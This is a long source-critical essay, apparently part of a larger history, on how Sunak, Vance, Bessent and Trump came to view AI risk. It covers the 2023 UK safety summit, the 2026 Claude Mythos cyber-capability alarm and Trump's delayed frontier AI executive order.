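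Sunak had seen the technology early. Clarke (2025) reports in *Matt Clifford*, an Observer profile, that Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford an unreleased ChatGPT in the summer of 2022. Clifford, a venture capitalist who had just become chair of the government's research agency ARIA, had it write a dialogue between God and the pope. The result astounded him, and he texted his wife, "What are our kids going to do?" He then arranged a meeting between Sam Altman and Sunak, who was not yet prime minister. The demonstration impressed Sunak, but according to several unnamed sources he did not grasp what it implied, and ChatGPT's public success a few months later caught him off guard.

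This was much like Biden's session with the laptop, but by Clarke's account it changed very little for months. People rarely tell reporters about demonstrations that changed no one's mind, so Clarke's story is unusual and rather valuable. It also makes Clifford look far-sighted, and the sources may have been his friends.

Sunak's public language had shifted before he met the three company heads. On the flight to Japan he said that Britain must introduce AI "safely and securely with guardrails in place", and UKTN (2023), a technology news site, found him more cautious than before. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, traced the change to the March letter. Until then, he said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. Tudorache wanted to show that Europe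 had moved first, but even as a critic of Sunak's policy he accepted that the alarm began in the spring, which agrees with UKTN's report from the time.

### Two versions of the Downing Street meeting

The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, is a joint statement by Sunak and the companies, so they had presumably all agreed the wording. Most of it is about opportunity and "guardrails". The sentence that attracted attention lists the risks the participants discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Apart from Boris Johnson's remark about terminators, this appears to be the first mention of existential threats from AI in a Downing Street text.

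The statement does not indicate who raised them, or mention a summit or testing models before release. The nearest thing is a general promise that the companies would work closely with the taskforce.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account 20 months later. After a polite discussion of what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his three visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed what he saw as a worrying declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the summit and got each to agree to give his government access to new models before release.

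If that is right, Sunak was worried before the meeting began. TIME's story is therefore evidence that he had already changed his mind, or at least that he was already paying attention to the subject. It does not support retellings in which the company heads alarmed him.

The visitors' surprise is slightly odd. According to the joint statement, the meeting was to discuss "safe and responsible AI". All three visitors had discussed regulation with Biden earlier that month, and Altman had also asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. They are unlikely to have been surprised that a head of government raised risk, though they may not have expected Sunak to go straight to the extreme cases, given what his ministers had published in March.

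TIME attributes its account to two people "with knowledge of the meeting", who may have attended on either side or heard about it afterwards. The account flatters Sunak, who stands up to three powerful men in it, and it gives the AI Safety Institute an appealing origin story at a time when a new government was reconsidering the institute's role. That doesn't make it false, and Sunak did announce the agreement on access on 12 June.

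### A statement six days too late

The declaration TIME describes is almost certainly the one in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The press release is dated 30 May, six days after the 24 May joint statement about the Downing Street meeting.

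The official record makes it unlikely that a second meeting, after 30 May, explains the discrepancy. When Sunak applied for a job at Anthropic in 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) recorded that he had met the company once in office, at the roundtable of May 2023, apart from any contact at large events such as the summit. Its footnote links to the joint statement of 24 May. TIME's chronology also fits that date, since it puts the meeting about three weeks before the speech of 12 June, which was 19 days after 24 May.

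Sunak or the company heads may instead have seen the text early. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that the center first shared the sentence with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that it then reached several of the big AI companies, where employees signed. By publication it had more than 350 signatures, which the center had verified by email or personal contact. Collecting that many takes time, so the three company heads could easily have signed before their visit on 24 May. Sunak would still have needed to hear about it, either in a briefing or from one of them at the meeting.

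Or the two sources, recalling a busy month long afterwards, may have merged events that happened close together. In his speech of 12 June, Sunak announced the deal he had struck at the meeting and told the audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". Anyone who remembered the speech and the meeting together could have moved the warning back by a few days. Sunak may also have asked about a different text. In the week of the meeting, Altman and two colleagues had published a blog post proposing an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices nuclear material. The March letter is less likely, since few people at the leading companies signed it.

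TIME also reports that Sunak invited his guests to a summit that Britain "was planning to host that November". The public did not hear of a summit until 7 June, and Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing on the August appointments, noted that the summit still had no final date. Officials may have had November in mind in May, but it is at least as likely that the sources or the writer added the month in hindsight. If so, they could have added the declaration in hindsight too.

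The evidence does not show whether TIME's account reflects an advance copy of the declaration or a mistaken memory. A Downing Street briefing note from before 24 May that mentioned the declaration would confirm the account, and the dates on which the three men signed it might too. A mistake would affect only the detail about the declaration, because the joint statement shows that the participants discussed existential threats that day.

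### Who proposed the summit

Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, give a different account of the same meeting in their GovAI history. They write that the company heads discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In this account the visitors suggested a summit, whereas in TIME's account Sunak issued invitations to one already being prepared.

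The two accounts can be reconciled if the company heads suggested the summit, Sunak agreed immediately and TIME's sources remembered only his part. A summit about future dangers, hosted by a government that did not want to regulate, suited the companies better than the law being developed in Brussels. They had also been making similar proposals in public. Altman's blog post called for an international safety organisation, and two weeks later ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped to create a global AI regulator based in Britain.

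But Sunak was already thinking about a British lead before the company heads arrived. On the plane to Japan he said that Britain had "a track record of being in a leadership position and bringing people together" on technology. In the joint statement he also described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion". If the company heads suggested a summit, he had already been looking for a role of that sort for at least a week.

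Clifford told MPs a week after the summit that Sunak had decided "in the summer" to hold it because of the timing (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Existing systems had already surprised their makers, Clifford said, and in 2024 companies would release new ones that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train. He said that nobody, including the makers, could predict what these systems would be able to do, and that by default almost anyone would be able to use them, including people who meant harm. He added that this was "not a doom and gloom story".

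Clifford was an adviser explaining his own project after it had gone well, and he introduced the reasoning with "I think". Still, the reason he gave is fairly mundane and unlikely to have been invented for effect. He did not mention the extinction statement or the cabinet room meeting when he explained the decision. The worry he described was mostly about misuse of powerful models, though he mentioned losing control to AI systems as a further, "more catastrophic" class of risk.

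### The advisers and effective altruism

Politico offered another explanation that September, involving effective altruism, under the headline "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes from AI. The movement's largest funder of this work is Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the centre of the dispute over Biden's advisers.

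Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) described some of the ties between the British taskforce, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was a technical adviser to the foundation and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which the government had named as a partner for the summit. The technology department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

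Clifford, who later ran the summit, had commercial ties to Hassabis, who was at the 24 May meeting. The Citizens, a campaign group critical of the summit, pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017.

Christiano and the other researchers around Hogarth arrived too late to explain Sunak's decision to hold the summit, though they could have influenced its agenda and the choice of tests. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the MPs that Hogarth had built the taskforce's advisory board and hired its experts after he became chair, which was after Sunak had announced the summit. Clifford's formal role at the summit dates from August, but he was involved much earlier. He had introduced Sunak to Altman in 2022, and he says on his website that he led the design of the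 taskforce. If one adviser helped to change Sunak's view that spring, it was most likely Clifford.

It would be hard to tell whether he influenced Sunak or Sunak agreed with him anyway. By May 2023 Hinton had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI, and Altman was asking senators for regulation. Sunak would have heard much the same message from the newspapers even with no effective altruists near him.

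Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, also gave a practical reason for the summit's emphasis on extreme risks. He told a reporter, whose article ITPro Today carried, that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. On this account, the choice had more to do with other diplomatic work than with Sunak's own fears. White was speaking for the government, but his account is more credible because he could have given a more flattering one, and the G7 did publish its own code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit.

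### Brexit and an election

Britain had left the European Union in 2020, and its ministers wanted to show what they could do with the freedom. The foreword to the March white paper linked Brexit to the goal of becoming an "AI superpower". Brexit had also left Britain outside the Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials coordinate policy. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* cited this absence to explain why AI was so prominent on Sunak's Washington agenda. On 12 June Sunak said that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

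These motives explain why Sunak would want to host a summit, but not why he wanted to in June when he hadn't in March. Every government since 2017 had promised that Britain would lead the world in some kind of AI, and a motive present for six years cannot explain a change within ten weeks. ChatGPT's popularity, the March letter and the May warnings are more likely explanations, with Brexit shaping how Sunak responded to them.

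The electoral explanation is weaker because AI would win Sunak few votes. He was unpopular and had to face voters by January 2025, and ITPro Today's article reported that people in Britain saw his interest in AI as image-building. But *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), written for the Institute for Government think tank, called the summit a success that the electorate was unlikely to notice. Gill thought Sunak was considering his legacy and perhaps his own future, and mentioned speculation that he might go to Silicon Valley if he lost office.

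Sunak's actions give a better idea of how worried he was, because they went beyond what he needed for publicity. He invited China over the objections of hawks in his own party. His officials asked the AI companies for their model weights, the closely guarded numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, relations became strained, and the government withdrew the request when it found that it could run its tests through a chat interface. The government also promised to keep funding the new institute at the same rate, £100 million over two years, until the end of the decade.

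Sunak did not legislate, however. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said on 26 October, in a speech where he also warned that humanity might, in an extreme and unlikely case, lose control of AI completely. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it". Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak the "inaction man". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit and thought it a good idea, was milder in his criticism. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Sunak's message had faltered slightly when he tried to balance a probably remote existential threat against the benefits of AI and its more practical risks.

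When accused of inaction, Sunak replied that a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, and so should first learn to test it. He funded that testing, which is consistent with believing that the danger was real but uncertain. It is also what one would expect from a prime minister who wanted AI companies to open offices in London.

### Sunak after office

Labour won the July 2024 election having promised "binding regulation" for the companies that make the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* argues that the institute now concentrates on security risks, and that its public material has replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped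 mentions of unequal outcomes. The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Rachovitsa attributes all this to a wish to align with Washington under President Trump. She does not suggest that a minister had come to think AI less dangerous, and the changes in name and policy are not evidence that one had.

By then Sunak was a backbench MP. On 9 October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets the jobs of former ministers, updated its letter about his paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. It published a separate *Advice Letter* (2025) about a similar post at Microsoft. Sunak told the committee that he would give his Anthropic pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. The conditions barred him, for two years after he left office, from lobbying the British government for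 Anthropic, contacting it on Anthropic's behalf or advising on British policy he had helped to make.

The committee saw no sign that he had taken any decision in office in the hope of getting the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic. The letter is good evidence about meetings and dates, but on motive it shows little more than that nobody had found a problem. Sunak attributed the offer to his background in finance and technology and his understanding of geopolitics, not to his time as prime minister. The committee still thought his policies could be seen as having benefited companies like Anthropic.

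The following month, Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson in an interview at a Bloomberg conference that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". He said companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) wrote that Sunak had once thought AI so risky that he organized the world's first safety summit, and concluded that his view had since "softened considerably".

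Olson may be right, but the quotation is about policy, and Sunak's position on policy has changed less than her contrast implies. In its March 2023 white paper, his government thought rules for foundation models premature, and in October he said he would not rush to regulate. His government came closest to supporting regulation in February 2024, when it wrote that it expected every country to eventually want mandatory measures for the most capable systems. "Not to regulate" is a real retreat from that expectation, but it is roughly the position he held at the time of the white paper.

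He also gave a reason that did not exist in 2023. When he announced the companies' promise of early access, his staff did not know what it meant in practice. By the end of 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three leading models before their public release. Someone who always preferred testing to legislation could conclude from that record that legislation was unnecessary, without thinking AI any safer than before.

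The record supports the opposite conclusion about equally well. TIME reported that the institute often doesn't publish its results or what the companies did about them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks, and that the need to preserve relations with the companies was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

The remark is therefore weak evidence of Sunak's beliefs. A former prime minister who had never favoured regulation and was now a paid adviser to two AI companies would probably have said the same thing whether or not his fear of AI had faded. His answer to a more direct question, such as whether he still thinks people could lose control of AI, would be much better evidence, as would private papers from the spring of 2023.

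In 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. Two of the people best placed to describe how Britain came to hold the summit have now gone on to work for Anthropic, one of the three companies in the cabinet room, so their future recollections of that spring will need to be treated with some care.

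## Vice President Vance, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Claude Mythos model in 2026

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Fifteen months later, the Wall Street Journal described an alarmed Vance warning the heads of the largest AI companies about cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. In between, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that in April 2026 the company gave a preview only to selected organisations.

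The two scenes appear to show Vance before and after a change of view. They are easier to check than Biden's film or Sunak's meeting, because Vance stated his earlier position in public and has talked about AI often since the call.

### Vance's position in 2025

At the Paris summit, Vance argued that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suggested that AI companies asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that worries about AI's dangers hung over the summit, so he was probably arguing with much of his audience. A month later, according to The Washington Times (2025), he said Americans should not be suspicious of AI and called himself a "proud member of both tribes", meaning the technology optimists and the populist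 right in President Trump's coalition.

But Vance also saw dangers in AI. On a visit to Les Invalides, the military museum in Paris, he compared it with the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, saying both were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". Sunil (2026) recalls the comparison in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance about pausing AI development in case systems escaped human control. Vance did not dismiss the idea, but he worried that China would carry on regardless.

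So a year before Mythos he had already encountered the argument about loss of control and believed that AI could do harm in the wrong hands. Any change in his view in 2026 would have to be toward a more specific or more urgent concern.

### The call with the company heads

Amrith Ramkumar, Brian Schwartz and Natalie Andrews published the main account, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026, the week before Trump's summit in China. The website SarkariForms reposted it. They reported that on a call in April, Vance told chief executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk that models like Mythos could start cyberattacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he said. They wrote that a White House briefing before the call "played a role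 in sparking" his concern.

The reporters attribute their account of the call to "people familiar with the matter". They do not say who briefed Vance, when, or what the briefers showed him. The phrase "played a role" also leaves room for other causes, which they do not name. They report that a briefing happened and that it mattered, but describe no scene like Biden's amazement at the laptop. The briefing papers would answer many of these questions, but the public cannot request them under the Presidential Records Act until January 2034.

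Several groups had a reason to describe Vance as alarmed. People at the companies would gain from a story in which the vice president took their warnings seriously, and Vance's aides would gain from one in which he took charge. Some administration officials already thought the White House was overreacting to Mythos, and they would have meant "alarmed" as a criticism. The mention of small-town banks and water plants is the most specific detail in the account. It suits a politician who made his name writing about struggling Ohio families, which makes it a little more likely that he really said it, but an aide choosing a vivid line for a reporter might well have picked the same one.

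The evidence for the call itself is stronger, because the call became public a month before the Journal's article. On 10 April CNBC reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned company heads about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) summarised the report and placed the call a week before Anthropic released Mythos. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* gives the same order of events. If the call took place in April, as the Journal wrote, it must have been in the first few days of the month.

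The lists of participants differ. Reuters included the heads of two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The Journal added Musk, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both lists may be incomplete. The descriptions of Vance differ more. He "questioned" the executives in the April account and "was alarmed" in the May account, which appeared while Washington was arguing about whether the White House had panicked.

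The date also shows that press coverage of Mythos did not cause his concern, since most of that coverage came after the release. Anthropic is a likelier source. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that the company had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before the release. Whoever gave the White House briefing probably got some of their information from Anthropic, which benefits when officials regard its models as powerful and its caution as justified.

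Other accounts soon left out the Journal's qualification. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* called the conversation an "ad-hoc AI safety summit" and wrote that Mythos had "sparked" the vice president's warning. Fortune had treated Bruce Reed's remark about the Tom Cruise film in much the same way.

### Bessent, Wiles and the banks

Most of the evidence about Bessent concerns his actions. He joined Vance on the call, and around the time of the release he summoned the heads of large banks at short notice to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg's reporters noted that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned financial institutions. The nearest was a web browser flaw that would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, so Bessent, or someone at the Treasury, had to work out what that meant for banks.

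Bessent's urgent meeting with bank chiefs risked frightening investors, so he had a good reason not to call it if he thought the danger was exaggerated. The meeting is therefore better evidence that he was worried than anything he might have told a reporter. But it isn't evidence that he changed his mind. Protecting the banks is his job, and no published statement shows that he previously thought AI hacking was unimportant. He may simply have turned his attention to a threat he had never had reason to consider.

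On 17 April, Bessent joined Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, for a meeting with Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reports that Anthropic called the discussion "productive" and the White House called it "productive and constructive". A Trump adviser was blunter: "This is a big problem. Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." On the adviser's account, Wiles was there to hear Amodei out and sort the true claims from the false ones, which is a normal part of a chief of staff's job.

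Two months later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Wiles, who did not usually work on AI, had been "receptive to Bessent's concerns" about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. If that is right, her concern came from his, and the two count as one piece of evidence about Mythos. The same article portrays Bessent as treating the issue as more urgent than others in the administration did. He and his allies thought that Cairncross had not responded adequately, while Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved. Axios' sources described Bessent as "sober" and as "the more reasonable actor" compared with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. These friendly descriptions come from a contest over who would run the policy, in which having raised the alarm early is an advantage.

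### What officials could check for themselves

Officials had to take Anthropic's word for what Mythos could do only briefly, if at all, because software flaws are unusually easy to verify. An engineer can try one and see whether it lets an attacker in. TheWrap mentions flaws that the model reportedly found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. Maintainers of both programs can test such reports whatever they think of Anthropic.

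*White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had also evaluated Mythos and described it as a "step up". The institute needs good relations with AI companies, but it is the most useful outside source because it had no part in Washington's arguments about Anthropic. The article appeared about two weeks after Vance's call, so the evaluation can support his concern but cannot have caused it unless the institute had shared its findings privately.

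US banks were also testing the model by the week of its release, heise online reported, and by early May the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products, according to Platformer. OpenAI had a cyber model with similar abilities, so the evidence of danger did not come from one company alone. Congress was slower to get information. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in late April, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described as one of the first such briefings for lawmakers.

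All these checks concerned hacking, which can be tested quickly. This may be why Mythos worried people in the administration whom years of more general warnings had not. No equally quick test exists for whether people will lose control of a future system, and an official who sees a model break into a browser learns little about that risk.

### Other reasons to act

Some officials wanted to use Mythos as much as they feared it. Before any agreement, Axios reported that the Treasury and other agencies had expressed interest in joining the preview. When Anthropic planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and the government, which Anthropic denied. This second concern was about the government's own access, and an administration that mainly wanted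 Mythos for itself would also have tried to keep others from using it.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its software for "all lawful uses". The company insisted on limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products, though the order was on hold while the courts considered the case. Mythos gave the company a chance to regain support in the government. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one US official told Axios, adding, "They're succeeding." The official may have been right about Anthropic's motives, but that doesn't tell us whether the model was dangerous. Another official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

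The dispute helps explain why Wiles met Amodei. It explains the call less well, because Vance and Bessent also spoke to Anthropic's competitors and asked about attacks on third parties.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led the administration's AI policy, thought the reaction was excessive. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said on his podcast. He did not think it was one, provided that people used the AI tools to strengthen their digital security. Sacks had built the hands-off policy that Mythos was putting in doubt, so he had good reason to play the model down, but he did not deny that it could be used for attacks. He disagreed about the size of the danger and about who should deal with it.

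Semafor reported that staff in Vance's office sided with the opponents of oversight. This is consistent with the accounts of Vance being alarmed, since someone can fear AI-enabled hacking and still oppose government review of new models. In the one sentence the Journal quotes from the call, Vance asked the companies to work together and did not threaten them with rules. His staff's position is evidence about policy but only weak evidence about his beliefs.

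### Vance from May to December 2026

At a White House briefing on 19 May, a reporter asked Vance whether the government needed a mandatory review of new AI models. According to Rev's *J.D. Vance White House Press Briefing on 5/19/26* (2026), he did not answer yes or no, but said the administration was "very focused" on whether "some other bad actor could use Mythos to target various cybersecurity vulnerabilities". He said he did not necessarily mean the model's developers. Earlier in his answer he had talked about winning the AI race, and afterwards he said AI could help find cures for diseases.

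Vance's own public statement is the best evidence in the case, and it matches the concern that the Journal's sources had described less than two weeks earlier. It also resembles his earlier remarks about Lafayette's sword, except that he now had in mind a particular weapon and a list of likely targets.

His other comments that year ranged much more widely. Political Wire (2026), quoting NBC News, reported that he found what he had read of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI "very profound". He told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he was uneasy about a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". These are moral and religious objections to how people use and treat AI. They may well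 be sincere, but Mythos did not prompt them, and they have little to do with hacking or loss of control.

On 14 September, reporters asked Vance about the question of control over AI. Amodei had published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down, and Altman had written that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Vance said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything," and compared the companies' requests for regulation to "a bit of a Trojan horse", a suspicion he had also voiced in Paris nineteen months earlier. He did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

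At the end of the month Vance was more explicit. He said many Americans think of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and added, "that's just not gonna happen." In the same remarks, reported in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He thought companies should respond to it with better defences, and that competition and existing product liability law should come before any large new set of rules. Sacks had recommended much the same in May. Two days after Vance's remarks, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that he had compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with governments' response to COVID-19.

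Vance's dismissal of Skynet is weak evidence of what he privately thinks about loss of control. On the day Vance told Americans not to be scared, Trump called recent concerns about AI a "hoax", as Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* reported. Even if Vance secretly feared losing control of AI, he would have been unlikely to contradict Trump. He was also rejecting a cartoon version of the danger, in which robots seize nuclear weapons, and he could do that while still worrying about subtler failures.

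His remarks about hacking deserve more weight. He could have followed the president and avoided the subject, but he said that some models had a "remarkable ability to enable hackers to hack into systems". He said this almost six months after the call, and the worry had lasted longer than the news about Mythos.

Ambition may also explain part of Vance's position. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called it a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they move beyond Trump. ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reported that Vance spoke in Alabama on 1 December, weeks after the party's heavy midterm losses, while weighing a presidential campaign. He warned there that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves" and that the next Democratic president would use it for censorship, according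 to Semblen's summary of the coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*.

Vance also accused the makers of nearly every major model of building their secular and progressive views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). His example was Claude, which he said had rewritten a home security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. In April he had worried that criminals might use an Anthropic model to shut down a water plant, but by December his complaint about the company's software was political.

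### Whether officials came round to AI safety

Platformer's column, published in the same week in May as the Journal's article, argued that the administration had "come to realize that all those AI safety concerns were no mere hand-wringing", and explained the change in one word, "Mythos." The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He also had a stake in being proved right, since he had criticised Vance's Paris speech at the time as dangerous negligence.

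The columnist had good evidence on policy. The White House was discussing government testing of AI models before their public release, which Trump's officials had mocked when Biden's did it. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Some of what followed went further than the column predicted. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and two of its models, Mythos and Fable, went offline. Amazon had contacted Bessent with its concerns about Anthropic's safety.

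The phrase "all those AI safety concerns" is too broad. The people whom Vance and Sacks dismissed in 2025 had several different worries, including hackers, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Mythos bore out the warnings about hackers, and the officials who acted on it talked about banks, water plants and software. In their published statements from spring 2026, none of them cited loss of human control as a reason for acting, and Vance ridiculed the idea in September.

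Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off an order on AI in May, two days after Vance was asked about it and declined to discuss specifics. In June Trump signed another order, which lets companies voluntarily submit models for review. German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called that order "a small but meaningful shift". The description fits Vance too. He seems to have become more worried about one danger that he already accepted in principle, but on the evidence so far, his opinion of the people who warn about other dangers has not changed since Paris.

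## President Trump and the 2026 order on frontier AI

About three hours before an Oval Office ceremony on 21 May 2026, the White House called off President Trump's signing of an executive order on frontier AI. Some of the company heads he had invited were already in the air. Twelve days later Trump signed an almost identical order, and ten days after that his commerce secretary forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

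Journalists attributed the cancellation largely to phone calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Published stories describe how Biden, Sunak and Vance were made more worried about AI, but Trump's callers wanted less caution. His policy changed twice within two weeks, but none of the main reports said that he had changed his mind about how dangerous AI is.

### From revocation to a draft order

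Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. According to a client briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, his administration then issued orders on AI education and on exporting American AI, told agencies in a December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws, and proposed a single national standard to Congress in March 2026. The firm sees most of this as deregulation and export promotion, and calls the June 2026 order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release.

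When the draft order reached Trump, the Commerce Department was already doing a version of what the order proposed. The department had signed agreements that year to test leading companies' models before release, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

The draft came after Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised alarm in April about Mythos and hacking. Most of the leaked text dealt with the government's own defences. It told agencies to secure their networks and hire more cybersecurity staff, and it put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. Section 3, which divided people, set up a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether its new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) would set the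 threshold with classified tests. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government early access to it for up to 90 days.

Most reports described this as 90 days before the public release, but the draft quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) counts the 90 days back from the date when the developer planned to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run important infrastructure. That date could be some time before the public release, so a company in a hurry would have minded it more. But under Section 3, nothing in the draft authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The drafters had evidently already heard the complaint about licensing and tried to answer it.

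Officials spent weeks negotiating the wording. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a Washington Post report that the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos from the Treasury. A week before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Although Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos, she rebuked Hassett on social media, saying that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

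Some of Trump's supporters also wanted more than the draft offered. In the week of the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release. Kahn writes that many people in Washington thought the order was settled.

### Five explanations for the cancellation

Trump gave his own reason to reporters in the Oval Office that Thursday. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he said. He thought the order got in the way of the American lead over China. He did not say which aspects he meant or mention that anyone had phoned him.

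Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. An unnamed source, quoted on the main reason the order was derailed, said that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks "hated it" too, and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.) The source didn't say that the callers had changed the president's mind. A government official was less specific, telling Axios, "It could be CEOs, or egos in general."

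Semafor gave the industry a larger role in the delay. Its sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to put the order on hold. They said the three succeeded because they could appeal to people there who wanted AI development to go as fast as possible, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office. The industry was divided, since OpenAI had supported the order, as had Anthropic by Kahn's account.

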